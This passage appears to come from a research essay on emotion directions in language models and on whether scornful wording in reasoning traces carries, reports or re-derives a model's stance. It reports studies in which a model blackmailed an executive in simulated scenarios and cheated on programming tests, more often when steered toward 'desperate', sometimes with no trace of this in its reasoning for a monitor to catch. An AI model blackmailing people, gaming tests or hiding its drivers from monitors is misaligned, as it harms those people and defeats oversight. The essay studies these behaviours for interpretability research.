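Emotional language may be a poor guide to the state behind it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a direction for each one, such as "desperate" or "calm".

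Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that an early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs of scenarios like the one Macar and colleagues used. Steering along the "desperate" direction raised this rate, and steering along the "calm" direction lowered it. Although the two studies used different models, both are consistent with an internal state that affects the decision, whether or not the model writes about its survival.

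A second experiment showed more clearly that behavior can change without emotional wording. The model was given programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. Steering away from "calm" increased cheating and produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning showed no emotion, so a paraphraser would have had nothing to neutralize.

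Results for small models are less clear. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered 23 models toward six emotions as they played games about trust, cooperation and bargaining. For Llama-3.2-1B with reasoning, emotional steering changed decisions by an average of 0.393 of the possible range, while steering in random directions changed them by 0.401. The two figures were also close for the other models, so most of the change could come from disturbing the activations in any direction. Emotional steering was slightly better than random steering at moving decisions the way psychologists would expect for people.

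Lin and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models changed their decisions more when they reasoned for longer, and that the longer reasoning contained more emotional words. They suggest that continued reasoning reinforces an early bias. The correlation doesn't show that emotional words made the models more susceptible, because longer text contains more words of nearly every kind and the researchers didn't edit the emotional ones.

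Words can also affect a model's internal state as it processes later text. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user writes that married life has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party in the same words. In the model's later layers, the "happy" direction was more active after "good" than after "hard", and the difference persisted into the identical description. "Hard" and "good" state different facts about the marriage, so this is evidence about context in general. It doesn't show whether a word that differs only in tone would have the same effect.

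### Three accounts of a scornful trace

There are at least three ways to explain a trace that says "Dana shamelessly hid a previous job" and then rejects Dana.

On the first account, the wording itself affects what the model writes next. If the model happens to write "shamelessly hid" when it might have written "left out", later criticism and rejection become more likely. The marriage example makes this plausible, as do the hinted traces that still influenced answers without the hint. The researchers did not separate tone from content in either case.

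On the second account, the words reflect an unfavorable internal stance that the model formed while reading the application. That stance produced both the scornful sentence and the rejection. The steering experiments show that one internal state can have both effects, and that it can also affect behavior without showing in the text.

On the third account, the model derives its stance on the omission from the facts twice, once when it writes the sentence and again when it gives the verdict. The two agree because the facts are the same. Removing self-preservation statements had a negligible effect, which fits this account and the second equally well.

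The second account needs care because a model's activations depend on the text. When a researcher replaces a sentence and reruns the model, the model computes new activations for the new sentence. A stance that remains after the edit must therefore come from text the researcher did not change, such as the application or the earlier steps.

The table shows what each account predicts, assuming that the paraphrases are sound and the model uses the trace.

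| Experiment | Words carry the stance | Words report the stance | Model derives the stance again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force a verdict after the neutral and control paraphrases | Rejection is less likely after the neutral one | Little difference | Little difference |
| Let the model continue after each | Later steps are milder after the neutral one | Scorn soon comes back | Scorn comes back if the model judges the omission again |
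| Add a fact in Dana's favor after the rewritten sentence | It helps Dana less after scornful wording | It helps less than it would have at the start of the application | It helps about as much as it would have at the start |
| Suppress the internal stance where the model reads the application, and keep the trace fixed | Little difference | Rejection is less likely | Little difference |

In the invented example from the full design, the probability of rejection was 0.77 after the stance-preserving paraphrase and 0.62 after the neutral one. Only the first account predicts a gap like that. If both had been about 0.77, distinguishing between the other two accounts would have required one of the last two experiments in the table.

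The accounts can also be true together. An unfavorable internal state could lead the model to write "shamelessly", and reading the word back could then strengthen that state. To check, a researcher could combine the two interventions, testing scornful and neutral wording both with the internal stance intact and with it suppressed from the rewritten sentence onward. If suppression brings the probability of rejection to 0.60 after either wording, the words would seem to affect the decision through the internal stance. If suppression instead gives 0.60 after the scornful wording and 0.42 after the neutral one, the gap in log-odds is about as large as before, and the words must affect the decision mainly in some other way. The researcher would also have to suppress random directions of the same size, since Lin and colleagues found that these can change decisions as much as emotional ones do.
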